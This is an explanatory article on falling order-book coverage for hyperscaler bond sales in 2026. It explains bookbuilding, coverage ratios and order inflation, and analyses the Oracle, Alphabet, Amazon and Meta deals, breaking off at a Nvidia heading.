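# The fall in order-book coverage for hyperscaler bond sales, February to July 2026

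## How does a bond sale collect orders, and what does the coverage ratio measure?

Apollo (2026), an American investment firm, estimates that investors ordered nearly $5 worth of bonds for every dollar's worth that hyperscalers sold in February 2026, but less than $2 worth in July. Hyperscalers are companies that run very large cloud data centres, usually Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. They have turned to the bond market to help pay for artificial intelligence data centres. According to TwentyFour Asset Management's *How hyperscaler issuance is reshaping the Treasury curve* (2026), these five companies and SpaceX had already sold more than $180 billion of dollar bonds in 2026, before the year was over.

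A bond is a loan that investors can trade. The borrower pays interest until a fixed date and then repays the principal. The bonds in these sales are investment grade, the upper band of credit ratings, which starts at BBB- or Baa3. Investors judge such a bond largely by its spread, the extra yield it pays over a government bond of similar maturity, measured in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). A new bond has no market price yet, so the banks managing the sale find the spread by proposing one, collecting orders and then proposing a lower one. The running list of orders is the order book. The coverage ratio, which Apollo charted, is the size of the order book divided by the amount of bonds sold.

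### A sale in one day

Members of IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, described in *Conflicts of interest and associated conduct risks* (2020) how frequent borrowers place and price bonds within a day, often after only a few hours of taking orders. These borrowers already have their legal documents on file and rarely hold investor roadshows beforehand. Banks seldom leave a book open overnight, because the market could move before morning. Amazon's dollar bond sale of 17 November 2025, its first in three years, provides figures for most of the steps.

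The banks start by announcing the sale and publishing initial price talk, the first spread they propose. Amazon's banks were Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley. Amazon sought to raise about $12 billion, and initial price talk on its longest bond, a 40-year, was 1.15 percentage points above the yield on US government bonds, according to *Amazon Attracts About $80 Billion of Orders for US Bond Sale*, a Bloomberg report published in Transport Topics.

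Banks set that opening spread generously wide to build momentum and to make sure that orders exceed the bonds on offer. Hotchkiss, Wang and Zhao (2026), in *Demand Elasticity in the Primary Market for Corporate Bonds*, studied 2,955 investment-grade dollar bonds sold between October 2019 and December 2023, and found that the average spread fell from 159 basis points at the start of a sale to 134 at the end.

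Investors then send in orders, each naming an amount and the spread at which the investor will buy. They can still withdraw if they don't like the final terms. The largest total the book reaches is called the peak book, and Amazon's was about $80 billion.

With that many orders in hand, the banks tighten the spread. ICMA, the trade body for international bond markets, explains in *Pre-sounding, bookbuilding and allocations* (2018) that this runs efficiently only if investors state plainly the spreads and deal sizes at which they would cut or cancel their orders. ICMA describes European practice and warns that American practice may differ. Amazon's banks cut the 40-year spread from 1.15 percentage points to 0.85, and investors withdrew about half of their orders. Hoffman and Laniyan report this book attrition, meaning the share of peak orders lost before pricing, in *US IG Wrap*, a market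 report from the data company 9fin. Sun (2025) gives the same account in *Amazon Raises $15 Billion in First U.S. Dollar Bond Sales*, citing Bloomberg.

Amazon lost half of its peak orders, which is a lot compared with the average bond in the sample that Hotchkiss and colleagues used. That bond lost 18.6% of its peak orders while its spread tightened by 25 basis points, or about 0.7% per basis point. Amazon lost about 1.7% per basis point, but the comparison is rough because the 30 basis points of tightening are for the 40-year bond, while the lost orders are for the whole deal.

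The banks and the borrower then set the spread and the final size. Amazon borrowed $15 billion, a quarter more than its first target. According to Euromoney's training guide *Bond Bookbuilding Post-launch*, investors get a short time to make final changes before the book closes, and afterwards they can reduce or remove orders but not add new ones. The orders that remain at pricing are the final book. If they total less than the bonds on offer, the borrower has to shrink or cancel the deal, or the banks have to buy the rest.

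Amazon split its $15 billion bond sale into six tranches, each with its own maturity and interest rate. The first to mature is $2.5 billion due in 2028, the last is $2 billion due in 2065, and the largest is $3.5 billion due in 2035 (*Amazon closes $15 billion multi-tranche bond offering*, 2025).

Then the banks ration the bonds among the investors. ICMA divides this work into reconciling duplicate orders, which arise because an investor can order through several banks, estimating how much of the demand is real, and allocating the bonds. Investors with a record of holding the company's bonds may get some preference over those who sell immediately. Trading in the secondary market, where investors deal with one another, gives the first outside check on the price. Amazon's bonds had not slumped by the Friday after its Monday sale, even though the order book had lost half its orders. Hoffman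 and Laniyan reported that the tranches' spreads that day ranged from 2 basis points tighter to 4 basis points wider than at the sale.

### One formula, several answers

The coverage ratio is

C = B / S

where B is the total of investor orders and S is the amount of bonds sold. Both letters leave room for choice. Here is Amazon's November sale measured four ways, taking half of the $80 billion peak as the final book:

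| | Against the first target ($12 billion) | Against the final size ($15 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Peak book (about $80 billion) | 6.7 times | 5.3 times |
| Final book (about $40 billion) | 3.3 times | 2.7 times |

A reader could have calculated the 6.7 ratio while the sale was still open, when Bloomberg had reported the orders and the target but there was no final size. Dividing orders by the target overstates coverage for any deal that grows during the day. Once the sale is over, there is little reason to divide by anything except the amount sold.

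Choosing between the peak and the final book is harder, and reporters differ. When Amazon sold $25 billion of bonds in July 2026, Fortune's *Amazon's $25 billion surprise bond sale dangled extra yield* (2026) gave coverage of 2.5 times, which matches the peak book of $62 billion. GlobalCapital's *The hyperscaler hype could be fading* gave 1.6 times, based on the final book of almost $41 billion. A series that uses peak books for some months and final books for others will show changes in coverage that come only from switching measures.

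The peak book counts orders at a spread that no investor will receive, so a bank can enlarge it by starting wider. The final book counts orders at the spread the borrower will pay, which makes it the better guide to demand for the deal as sold. But it also depends on how far the banks cut the spread. Had Amazon's banks stopped at 1.00 point on the 40-year bond, more orders would probably have stayed and final coverage would have been higher, but Amazon would have paid more. GlobalCapital's *Don’t fear attrition, watch the spread*, an opinion column about a run of European deals that lost between 39% and 52% of their orders, similarly argues that heavy attrition may show only that the starting price was too cheap.

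What counts as normal coverage also depends on whether the ratio uses the peak or the final book. In Hotchkiss and colleagues' sample, the peak book averaged 4.4 times the bonds sold, which their average attrition reduces to roughly 3.6 times for the final book. BNY's *IG issuance shatters record as investors focus on quality* gives average coverage of 4.03 times across investment-grade deals in the first half of 2026. Coverage of nearly 5 times is therefore good but not extreme if it refers to a peak book, and coverage below 2 times is low for either book.

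Coverage also varies by tranche and currency. Apollo defines its ratio for an "initial debt offering tranche", and coverage of a single tranche can differ widely from coverage of the whole deal. Alphabet's £1 billion 100-year bond, a small and unusual piece of sterling debt, drew £9.5 billion of orders, or 9.5 times coverage, according to TwentyFour Asset Management. Amazon sold C$14 billion of bonds against C$28 billion of orders, or 2 times coverage, according to Wealth Professional's *Tech giant raises $14 billion in Canada's largest corporate bond sale*. The ratio also depends on how an analyst combines tranches. If a company sells a $1 billion tranche covered 9 times and a $9 billion tranche covered 3 times, the simple average is 6 times, but the deal as a whole is covered 3.6 times, with $36 billion of orders for $10 billion of bonds.

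Strictly, a deal that is 5 times covered has orders equal to five times the bonds on offer, so it is oversubscribed by four times its size. Hardly anyone in the market keeps to this distinction. Apollo uses "3x cover" and "3x oversubscribed" to mean the same thing, and most readers can safely do the same. Percentages are easier to misread. GlobalCapital put the final oversubscription of a €2.55 billion AstraZeneca deal at 170%, but its own figures (€8.4 billion of orders, 44% of them lost) give coverage of 1.84 times. That would be 84% oversubscribed in the strict sense and 184% in the loose one.

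### The comparison with a Treasury auction

Coverage is calculated in nearly the same way as the bid-to-cover ratio reported after every sale of US government debt, and people sometimes use that name for both. The US Treasury's auction rules, *31 CFR Part 356*, define bid-to-cover as the total amount bid for divided by the total amount awarded, excluding the Federal Reserve's purchases for its own account.

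The numerators are very different, though. A competitive bidder at a Treasury auction names an amount and a yield before a published deadline, and the rule is that "You are bound by your bids after the closing time." Anyone who bids for three times what they want, at a yield low enough to win, may have to buy all of it. An investor in a corporate sale can place an order at 115 basis points over Treasuries and withdraw it without penalty if the spread falls to 85. Bid-to-cover also has a weakness, since it counts bids at yields too high to win, but those bids were still firm offers, whereas a peak book includes many orders that investors later withdrew.

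The two ratios also become public in different ways. The US Treasury (2014) lists bid-to-cover among the items in the press release announcing each auction's results. For corporate sales, the figures mostly come from unnamed people close to the deal. Bloomberg's numbers for Amazon's November sale came from people who asked not to be identified because the details were private, and all three banks declined to comment. Wealth Professional reported that the source for Amazon's Canadian sale was not authorised to disclose the information. Data companies collect and sell these figures, which is how Hotchkiss and colleagues got their sample.

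These people may well be accurate, but a bank selling a bond has an interest in the book looking full while the sale is open. In BloombergQuint's *Transparency Push Eyes a Bastion of Asia Bond-Market Secrecy*, an investor in Asian dollar bonds complained that voluntary disclosures were hard to verify and would tend to come only from deals with well-spread books. European banks have somewhat tighter conventions. A bank that cites the ICMA (2023) standard in a book update is stating that the total excludes any orders the bank knows or reasonably suspects to be inflated, and that the banks' own trading-desk orders are shown separately.

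### Orders larger than the demand behind them

An inflated order is one for more bonds than the investor wants. According to ICMA, an investor may place one because it expects the banks to scale its order back, overestimates how many bonds its own funds will take, or plans to sell part of its allocation immediately at a profit. Of these reasons, the expectation of being scaled back distorts the coverage ratio most.

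Suppose investors between them truly want D dollars of bonds, and each expects coverage of c, so that an order will be filled at one part in c. To end up with the right amount, each investor multiplies its order by c. The book is then B = D × c, and the reported coverage is

C = (D / S) × c

In the hypothetical example below, every investor pads its order to the same degree, and the banks scale all orders back equally.

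| True demand per $1 of bonds (D/S) | Coverage investors expect (c) | Coverage reported (C) | Bonds received per $1 truly wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.25 | 4 | 5 times | $0.80 |
| $1.25 | 1.6 | 2 times | $0.80 |
| $0.80 | 4 | 3.2 times | $1.25 |

Investors want and receive the same amount of bonds in both of the top two rows. Reported coverage falls from 5 times to 2 only because they expected less competition. The bottom row is dangerous for investors because true demand is less than the bonds on offer, even though the deal looks comfortably covered at 3.2 times. Every investor receives a quarter more than they wanted and so has a reason to sell.

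Investors also base their expectations on earlier results. If they expect coverage of 4 times, see 5 and plan for 5 at the next sale, the same true demand produces coverage of 6.25 times. If true demand is slightly below the amount on offer, coverage instead shrinks from sale to sale. Small changes in true demand can therefore cause large swings in the ratio. Real investors would not follow the formula this far, because banks discount or exclude orders that look too large for an investor's assets, and because padding an order is risky when others might drop out.

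Some well-known deals look like the bottom row of the table. Orders for Saudi Aramco's $12 billion bond reached $100 billion at one point, but the bond then fell below its issue price (GlobalCapital, *Order inflation takes blame for Aramco bond slide*). Uzbekistan's first international bond drew $8.5 billion of orders for $1 billion, including up to $300 million from a single investor, and both tranches were down 0.7 points the next day (GlobalCapital, *I like big books and I cannot lie*). Public authorities have tried to curb inflated orders. The French debt office asked fast-trading investors to send orders that reflected their true demand (GlobalCapital, *Tackling inflated orders is everyone’s duty*). Hong Kong's securities regulator proposed conduct rules against inflated demand and misleading messages about the state of the book (KPMG, *SFC consultation on bookbuilding and placing activities*,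 2021). The rules that followed banned anonymous orders, but GlobalCapital's early assessment was that they had changed little (*HK bookbuilding rules*).

It is not settled how common padding is. Some of the regulators that IOSCO surveyed said inflated orders "were not common". The most detailed evidence is in *Investor demand in syndicated bond issuances*, by Hillebrand, Mravlak and Schwendner, who had data on all 11,935 individual orders from 97 sales by the euro area's two rescue funds between 2014 and September 2020. They reasoned that padding would make orders unusually large, while broad interest would increase the number of orders. The size of the book had a correlation of 87.3% with the number of orders and 61.1% with the average order size, and they found no sign of significant inflation.

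That is decent evidence for those funds, but it does not carry over easily to hyperscalers. A correlation of 61.1% leaves room for some padding, and one of the paper's three authors works for one of the funds. More importantly, total orders across the 97 sales were only 2.1 times the bonds sold. Investors who expect coverage of about 2 have much less reason to pad their orders than those who expect 5.

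The $40 billion drop in Amazon's order book in November 2025 could therefore have two explanations. The bankers who spoke to Hoffman and Laniyan favoured price sensitivity, saying that so many bonds were on offer that investors could be choosy. One added that buyers could drop out because they expected another Amazon deal the following year. Cuts to padded orders would also shrink the book. As the spread tightens and some investors leave, those who remain expect less competition, so anyone who ordered four times what they wanted has to cut back or risk receiving too much. In the formula, halving c halves the book even if D stays the same. Telling the two explanations apart would require data on individual orders. Hillebrand and colleagues had that data for the rescue funds, but the press reports on Amazon's sale do not include it.

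## Why did the February and March sales draw record orders?

Investors placed record orders for hyperscaler bonds in February and March 2026, although they had withdrawn half of their orders for Amazon's bonds during its November 2025 sale. Orders for Oracle's sale on 2 February peaked at about $129 billion, the highest peak on record. Alphabet's sale on 9 February drew more than $100 billion. Orders for Amazon's sale on 10 March peaked slightly lower than Oracle's, but the $119 billion that remained at pricing was the largest final book on record.

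The February and March sales drew record orders partly because they were so large. The table compares them with three sales from late 2025, counting only dollar bonds. The figure for Oracle's September sale comes from Bloomberg's *Oracle Raises $18 Billion in Second-Biggest Bond Sale This Year* (2025), and most of the final order-book figures come from a ranking by the Japanese bank MUFG (2026).

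| Sale | Bonds sold | Peak book | Final book | Peak coverage | Final coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle, September 2025 | $18bn | nearly $88bn | – | 4.9 times | – |
| Meta, October 2025 | $30bn | $125bn | $116bn | 4.2 times | 3.9 times |
| Alphabet, November 2025 | $17.5bn | about $90bn | – | 5.1 times | – |
| Oracle, February 2026 | $25bn | $129bn | $109bn | 5.2 times | 4.3 times |
| Alphabet, February 2026 | $20bn | over $100bn | under $101bn | over 5 times | under 5.1 times |
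| Amazon, March 2026 | $37bn | $126bn | $119bn | 3.4 times | 3.2 times |

Coverage in February was about the same as in the autumn, and Amazon's March sale had the lowest coverage of the six sales. Investment-grade dollar deals had averaged 4.1 times coverage up to that point in 2026, according to *Amazon Raises $37B From US Bond Sale That Could Hit $50B*, a Bloomberg story in Transport Topics. Amazon's coverage was below that average on either order book, and Oracle's final coverage was barely above it.

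The size of the sales does not fully explain the record orders, though. Amazon sold $25 billion of bonds in July, the same amount as Oracle in February, but its orders peaked at less than half of Oracle's.

### Oracle, 2 February

Bond investors had spent the winter worrying about Oracle. It had a BBB rating, two steps above junk, and depended heavily on a single customer, OpenAI. Spreads on the bonds it sold in September had since widened by 60 to 80 basis points and its shares had lost roughly half their value, according to TwentyFour Asset Management's *Oracle clears the supply cloud with record demand* (2026). One group of investors had sued, alleging that Oracle misled them in September about how much more debt it would need, the capital markets magazine IFR reported in *US$50bn funding blitz shows Oracle’s market access* (2026).

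Future borrowing hurts the holders of existing bonds in two ways. More debt makes the company riskier. Each new sale also usually has to offer a little extra yield to attract buyers, and investors who expect more sales will want a wider spread on the old bonds too.

On Sunday 1 February, the day before the sale, Oracle (2026) announced that it planned to raise $45–50 billion during 2026 to pay for the year's expansion. About half would come from equity, meaning shares and securities that later convert into shares, and the rest from a single bond sale. Some bond investors had expected Oracle to sell $40–60 billion of debt in 2026, according to *Oracle US$25bil bond frenzy helps ease fears* (2026), a Bloomberg story in The Star, so a $25 billion sale with no more that year was good news for them.

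Oracle said it "does not expect to issue additional bonds" in 2026, a looser commitment than the promise IFR reported. The plan also left out the loans that developers were raising to build data centres for Oracle to rent, including $38 billion for sites in Texas and Wisconsin.

Even so, the spreads on Oracle's existing bonds fell by about 30 basis points, which is a price gain of a little over 2% on a 10-year bond. The bond investor TwentyFour Asset Management attributed both the earlier weakness and the recovery to supply. It thought investors had wanted extra yield because they didn't know how many more bonds were coming, not because they had lost faith in Oracle's business.

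The rally probably reflected some relief about Oracle itself as well as about supply, though there is no good way to split the 30 basis points between them. Oracle announced the limit on bonds and the $25 billion of equity together, and the equity also made its debt safer, because shareholders take losses before bondholders do. A measure of Oracle's credit risk eased by the most since April 2021. The three main rating agencies also kept their ratings unchanged, although Moody's and S&P had negative outlooks and Oracle later suffered a downgrade.

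The rally also made the new bonds look cheap while the banks were collecting orders. The banks opened the 10-year bond at a spread of 175 basis points, about where Oracle's existing 10-year bonds had traded before the announcement. On the day of the sale, those existing bonds were at about 140. Investors could therefore order a nearly identical bond at a spread about 35 basis points wider, and cancel if the banks cut the spread too far.

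The banks then cut the spread on every fixed-rate tranche by 30 basis points. The figures below, with spreads in basis points, are from Informa Connect's *Big Volume From a Thin Calendar* (2026), a report on the day's sales. Interest on the small floating-rate tranche resets with a short-term rate, so its spread is not comparable with the others.

| Tranche | Bonds sold | Initial price talk | Final spread | Peak book | Final book | Orders lost |
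|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-year fixed | $3.0bn | 125 | 95 | $12.2bn | $12.05bn | 1% |
| 3-year floating | $0.5bn | – | – | $2.8bn | $2.1bn | 25% |
| 5-year | $3.5bn | 145 | 115 | $15.75bn | $14.27bn | 9% |
| 7-year | $3.0bn | 160 | 130 | $16.6bn | $13.65bn | 18% |
| 10-year | $5.0bn | 175 | 145 | $25.4bn | $23.0bn | 9% |
| 20-year | $2.25bn | 200 | 170 | $15.1bn | $10.3bn | 32% |
| 30-year | $5.0bn | 210 | 180 | $24.2bn | $20.5bn | 15% |
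| 40-year | $2.75bn | 225 | 195 | $17.4bn | $12.77bn | 27% |
| Whole sale | $25.0bn | | | $129.45bn | $108.64bn | 16% |

The total of the final books shows that the $109 billion final book MUFG listed for Oracle was for this sale. The September 2025 sale never had that many orders, even at its peak.

Oracle lost about 0.5% of its orders for each basis point of tightening, a little less than the average in Hotchkiss and colleagues' sample and far less than Amazon in November. The losses varied widely between tranches. Orders for the fixed 3-year bond hardly changed, while the same cut in spread reduced orders for the 20-year by almost a third. A given cut costs the buyer of a longer bond more because the lower yield applies for more years. That cannot be the only reason for the differences, though, since the 30-year lost half as large a share of its orders as the 20-year.

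Final coverage was much more even, between 4.0 and 4.6 times for every tranche. Oracle and its banks announced the tranche sizes only after they had set the final spreads, so they could sell more of the maturities investors wanted most. In a sale run this way, a tranche's coverage is a poor guide to whether investors preferred that maturity.

Investors who stayed in the order book got no discount. Informa Connect calculated an average new-issue concession (the extra yield a new bond pays over the same borrower's comparable existing bonds) of minus 0.86 basis points. For the 10-year bond, it took the spread of 140 basis points on Oracle's existing 2035 bonds and added 5 for the slightly longer maturity. The new bond priced exactly at the resulting fair spread of 145. Four of the seven fixed-rate tranches priced at fair value, and the other three priced between 1 and 3 basis points below it.

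IFR reported instead that the bonds did come with concessions. The two accounts may differ only in the adjustments. Before any adjustment, the new 10-, 30- and 40-year bonds paid 2 to 5 basis points more than Oracle's existing bonds of similar maturity. Either way, any concession was tiny for a sale of this size from a borrower in Oracle's position.

Oracle was the weakest credit of the three but drew the biggest peak book. It paid much more than the others. Its 10-year spread of 145 basis points was about 50 above the average for BBB companies, and 82 above what Alphabet paid for the same maturity a week later. Investors could also gain if the fears about Oracle faded. Analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence thought the 40-year bond's spread could shrink by 50 basis points over time from its opening level of 225. If Oracle kept to its plan, this sale was also the only chance to order new Oracle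 bonds in 2026.

Relative to the amount sold, however, demand for Oracle's bonds was no higher than for Alphabet's. It was much lower than for those of GE Vernova, a power-equipment maker that sold $2.6 billion of bonds on the same day and drew final orders for 8.2 times that amount.

The confidence had faded by 27 February, when the spread on Oracle's 40-year bond had widened from 195 to about 240 basis points and the bond was among the five worst performers in ADMISI's *New Issue Performance* (2026), a broker's list of recent sales. Investors who dropped out when the banks cut the spread could have bought the bond within four weeks at a wider spread than the initial price talk. Fear of more supply from Oracle is a poor explanation for the widening, because the company had no more bonds planned. In The DESK's *Oracle balances debt issuance with equity reflecting investor caution* (2026),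 Morgan Stanley analysts had predicted a good initial reaction but were cautious about the longer term, because the build-out would need capital for years.

### Alphabet, 9–10 February

Alphabet, Google's parent, was a much safer borrower than Oracle. Its Aa2/AA+ rating is near the top of the scale, and the 50-year bond it sold in November had since risen in value, while Oracle's September bonds had fallen.

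Alphabet set out on Monday 9 February to raise about $15 billion and sold $20 billion of bonds in seven tranches. The banks first offered the 40-year bond at a spread of roughly 120 basis points and priced it at 95, according to a Bloomberg story in The Star's *Alphabet taps global markets in AI arms race* (2026). MNI's *Corporate Bond Update* (2026) lists the other final spreads. The lowest was 27 basis points, on the 3-year bond, and the 10-year, the largest tranche at $4.25 billion, priced at 63.

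Orders for Alphabet's dollar sale passed $100 billion, a little over 5 times the amount sold. Bloomberg did not give the final book, but it must have been no larger than $101 billion, the smallest final book in MUFG's ranking, because Alphabet does not appear there. If the sale lost orders at the average rate that Hotchkiss and colleagues found, a $100 billion peak would have shrunk to about $81 billion, or coverage of 4.1 times. That is only an estimate, and the other hyperscaler sales lost between 6% and half of their orders.

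Investors had reason to expect more borrowing from Alphabet when they placed their orders. The week before, it had said it might spend up to $185 billion on capital projects in 2026, more than in the previous three years combined. Morgan Stanley expected hyperscalers as a group to borrow $400 billion in 2026, up from $165 billion in 2025, and its head of US credit strategy expected this issuance to widen corporate spreads. Bank of America's January estimate for the five largest was lower, at more than $300 billion.

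Alphabet responded to the worry about supply by spreading its bonds over several markets. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in $20 Billion USD-Denominated Bonds Offering* (2026), published on the day of the dollar sale, mentioned that sterling and Swiss franc sales might follow, and they did the next day. Bloomberg's *Alphabet Sells Almost $32 Billion Bonds as Tech Races to Fund AI* (2026) contrasted Alphabet's use of smaller markets, intended to avoid overwhelming any single one, with Oracle's decision to limit the total it sold.

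Alphabet's sterling sale raised £5.5 billion in five tranches, almost twice the previous record for a corporate bond sale in sterling. Its Swiss franc sale, also in five tranches, raised 3.055 billion francs, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in Record Inaugural £5.5 Billion and CHF 3.055 Billion Bonds Issuances* (2026). Altogether, Alphabet borrowed the equivalent of $31.5 billion in two days, more than a third of it outside the dollar market.

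Total sterling orders were just under £30 billion, according to GlobalCapital's *What Alphabet's 100 year bond tells us about the credit cycle* (2026). The £1 billion 100-year bond accounted for £9.5 billion of them. Without it, coverage of the sterling sale falls from about 5.4 times to 4.5, much closer to coverage of the dollar sales. British pension funds and insurers need very long bonds to match what they owe, and companies rarely issue them in sterling. No technology company had sold a 100-year bond in any currency since Motorola in 1997.

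Some buyers probably did not plan to hold Alphabet's 100-year bond to maturity. GlobalCapital suggested that many expected to be able to sell it on, even if they did not necessarily expect Alphabet to survive for a century. But a small rise in interest rates can sharply lower the price of a bond this long. Austria sold 100-year bonds in 2017 at slightly under face value, and in the week of Alphabet's sale investors were bidding 58.60 for each 100 of face value.

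Alphabet's sterling orders were worth about $41 billion at that week's exchange rate, so it attracted more than $140 billion in orders across dollars and sterling alone. That is more than Oracle attracted, although the press called Oracle's sale the record.

Investors were so keen that they accepted weak legal protection. Most investment-grade bonds include a change-of-control covenant, a clause that protects investors if another company takes over the borrower. Alphabet's bonds had none, and neither did Oracle's February bonds or Meta's October ones, Anthony Canales of the research firm Covenant Review told Reuters (*Alphabet bonds' lack of guardrails highlights investor confidence*, 2026). He said investors accepted this because they saw little risk of needing the clause with companies this large, an assumption that is reasonable for Alphabet but less so for Oracle.

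### Amazon, 10–11 March

The United States was at war with Iran by the time Amazon came to market. IFR's *Amazon makes market history with largest corporate bond sale ever* (2026) reports that oil prices had jumped by 30% and that no company sold investment-grade dollar bonds on Monday 9 March. Markets steadied overnight after President Trump hinted that the war would end soon, and Amazon announced its sale at about 7.30am New York time on Tuesday.

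According to a banker on the deal, the banks sold the dollar bonds first because they thought this would give them a better chance to set the tone in a nervous market. They might normally have started with euros, because European markets open first. Amazon had sought $25–30 billion and raised $37 billion, in 11 tranches with maturities of 2 to 50 years. Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) files to sell corporate debt* (2026) lists opening spreads ranging from 55 basis points on the fixed-rate 2-year bond to 155 on the 50-year, with the 10-year at 100. The final spread on the 50-year was 130.

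Orders for Amazon's bonds peaked at $126 billion and fell only about 6%, to $119 billion, by pricing. Fortune's coverage figure of 3.2 times matches that final total. The ratio was lower because Amazon borrowed more than the $30 billion it first sought, which the peak orders would have covered 4.2 times.

Several people in the market argued that the war increased demand for Amazon's bonds. MUFG thought global investors were looking for safety in companies with strong balance sheets. Robert Tipp of the asset manager PGIM said companies now had a clearer interest in protecting their credit quality than governments did, so some investors were moving from government bonds into corporate ones. Slawomir Soroczynski of Crown Agents Investment Management warned against treating the sale as a measure of demand for corporate bonds in general, because few borrowers are as strong as Amazon.

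Other borrowers also found plenty of buyers that day, however. Amazon's was one of 11 investment-grade sales on the Tuesday, which together raised $66 billion, the most ever in a single day. Honeywell alone sold $16 billion. Companies that had held back while the market was shut were all selling bonds at once, and investors had cash ready. The strong demand is at least as consistent with a general reopening of the market as with a rush into Amazon in particular.

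After the sale, investors had no reason to expect Amazon to stop borrowing for long. It planned to spend $200 billion on data centres, chips and other projects in 2026, and to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. Together, these would push its free cash flow below zero. John Servidea of JPMorgan, which led the sale, said hyperscalers might sell as much as $400 billion of bonds in public markets in 2026. He thought the Oracle, Alphabet and Amazon deals had only brought borrowing back into line with market expectations.

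Marcus Ashworth, a Bloomberg Opinion columnist, argued that Amazon had to sell its bonds cheaply because of this coming supply. In The Star's *Amazon’s mega bond sale is cheap*, he calculated that the new bonds paid on average about 10 basis points more than Amazon's existing debt, even after the banks cut the opening spreads. They also paid about 20 basis points more than the average AA-rated company's bonds. Amazon's 10-year bond had a wider spread than the one it sold four months earlier.

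The low book attrition supports the first half of the argument, that the bonds were cheap. The banks cut the spread on Amazon's longest bond by 25 basis points, only slightly less than in November, but this time almost all investors stayed, as one would expect if the final terms were still attractive. Oracle's sale also fits the argument, since Oracle paid no concession by Informa Connect's measure and lost 16% of its orders. So Amazon won its record final book partly by paying a higher yield. On $37 billion of bonds, 10 basis points cost $37 million a year.

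The second half, that future supply was the reason, is harder to establish. Investors usually want extra yield to buy bonds during a war, and Amazon was selling on the first day after the market had shut. The premium over other AA companies is better evidence because the war affected their bonds too, though an average across many companies and maturities is a rough comparison. The contrast with Oracle also points towards supply. Oracle, rated BBB, had told investors it was finished borrowing for the year and paid about nothing extra over its own existing bonds, while Amazon, a far stronger company with more borrowing ahead, paid 10 basis points. But Oracle sold in a calm market, so supply may not explain the whole difference.

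On 11 March Amazon sold €14.5 billion of bonds in eight tranches, its first sale in euros and the largest by any company in that currency. It had aimed for at least €10 billion. Together with the dollar bonds, the total was $53.8 billion, which beat the $49 billion record Verizon had held since 2013. Amazon paid somewhat more than Alphabet did in euros, according to GlobalCapital's *Amazon delivers record breaking euro bond debut* (2026).

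IFR put total demand across the two currencies at the equivalent of $158 billion. Subtracting the dollar orders leaves $32 billion to $39 billion for the euro bonds, depending on whether IFR counted the peak or the final dollar book. The euro bonds were worth about $16.8 billion, so orders covered them only about 1.9 to 2.3 times in the same week that Amazon set the record for dollar orders.

Ashworth expected demand to reach a limit even if the bonds stayed cheap, because fund managers would not want too much of their money in one sector. Ashworth cited as a precedent the borrowing spree by Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states about a decade earlier. Investors initially welcomed those bonds for their extra yield and diversification, then lost interest once they owned a lot of them and the borrowers refused to keep paying more.

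## What changed in the sales from April to June?

Meta, the chipmaker Nvidia and the rocket and AI company SpaceX each sold $25 billion of dollar bonds between 30 April and 23 June 2026. Peak orders for each sale were below $100 billion, compared with $129 billion for Oracle's sale of the same size in February.

| Sale | First target | Peak book | Final book | Peak coverage | Final coverage | Spread on the longest bond |
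|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 30 April | $20–25bn | $96bn | – | 3.8 times | – | 147 basis points (40-year) |
| Nvidia, 15 June | $20bn | $85bn | – | 3.4 times | – | about 65 (30-year) |
| SpaceX, 23 June | at least $20bn | almost $90bn | $73bn | 3.6 times | 2.9 times | 175 (30-year) |

Peak coverage was about the same as for Amazon's March sale, so on this measure most of the fall from over 5 times in February had happened by March.

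Of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, only Meta is a hyperscaler in the usual sense. The other two are AI borrowers, but Nvidia mostly sells chips to the companies that build data centres. Analysts expected it to spend $7.95 billion on capital projects in its fiscal year, according to Axios' *AI debt boom ramps up with Nvidia bond sale* (2026), while Meta planned to spend at least $125 billion. SpaceX is harder to classify because it sells computing power to AI companies as well as running rocket and satellite businesses. The fund manager Aviva Investors (2026) leaves both Nvidia and SpaceX out of its count of hyperscaler bonds because their capital spending covers a broad range of other activities.

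### Meta, 30 April

Meta raised its forecast for 2026 capital spending to between $125 billion and $145 billion on 29 April, and launched its bond sale the next day. *Meta Looks to Raise as Much as $25 Billion With Jumbo Bond* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by Advisor Perspectives, reports that the banks first offered the 40-year bond at a spread of as much as 180 basis points. Meanwhile, Meta's shares were having their worst day in six months because shareholders doubted that the AI spending would earn enough.

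Bloomberg Law's *Meta Sells $25 Billion of Debt as Investor Worry, Fatigue Builds* (2026) reported that day that investors were showing "some signs of fatigue". It cited peak orders of $96 billion, down from around $125 billion for Meta's October sale, and wider spreads than in October on nearly all of the six tranches.

The drop in orders is weak evidence by itself because Meta also sold 17% fewer bonds. Orders fell by 23%, but peak coverage fell only from 4.2 times to 3.8. Press reports give only the peak order book, not the final one. If Meta lost orders after the peak at the average rate that Hotchkiss and colleagues found, its final book would have been about $78 billion, or coverage of 3.1 times.

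The wider spreads are better evidence of weaker demand. Meta's 40-year bond priced at a spread of 147 basis points, according to The Technology Express' *Meta Raises $25B Bonds as AI Debt Demand Weakens* (2026). Its October 40-year bond priced at 110, according to The DESK's *Origination*. Investors ordered fewer bonds even though the bonds paid more, and a smaller sale cannot explain that. The extra 37 basis points cost Meta $3.7 million a year on every $1 billion it borrowed at that maturity.

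Apart from any worries about Meta, investors were somewhat uneasy about AI bonds in general. Shortly before Meta's sale, bonds linked to data centres had fallen after a report that OpenAI had missed its own targets for users and sales. Tony Trzcinka, a portfolio manager at Impax Asset Management, expected demand for Meta's bonds to hold but said "the market is demanding concessions".

Alphabet's euro bond sale five days later suggests that much of the problem was specific to Meta. Alphabet paid an average new-issue concession, the extra yield over its existing bonds, of 8.8 basis points, only 1 basis point more than on its previous euro sale, according to The Star's *Alphabet returns to euro debt market for AI deal* (2026). Its spreads were nevertheless wider than in November. Aviva Investors found that the spreads on Meta's bonds had widened significantly compared with those of its peers,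 and that its longer bonds traded in line with those of many BBB companies despite its AA- rating. It attributed this to Meta's high spending, its narrower business and doubts about how it would make money from AI. Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft rent out computing capacity to other companies, which gives them a more direct way to earn back what they spend on data centres.

### Nvidia, 15 June

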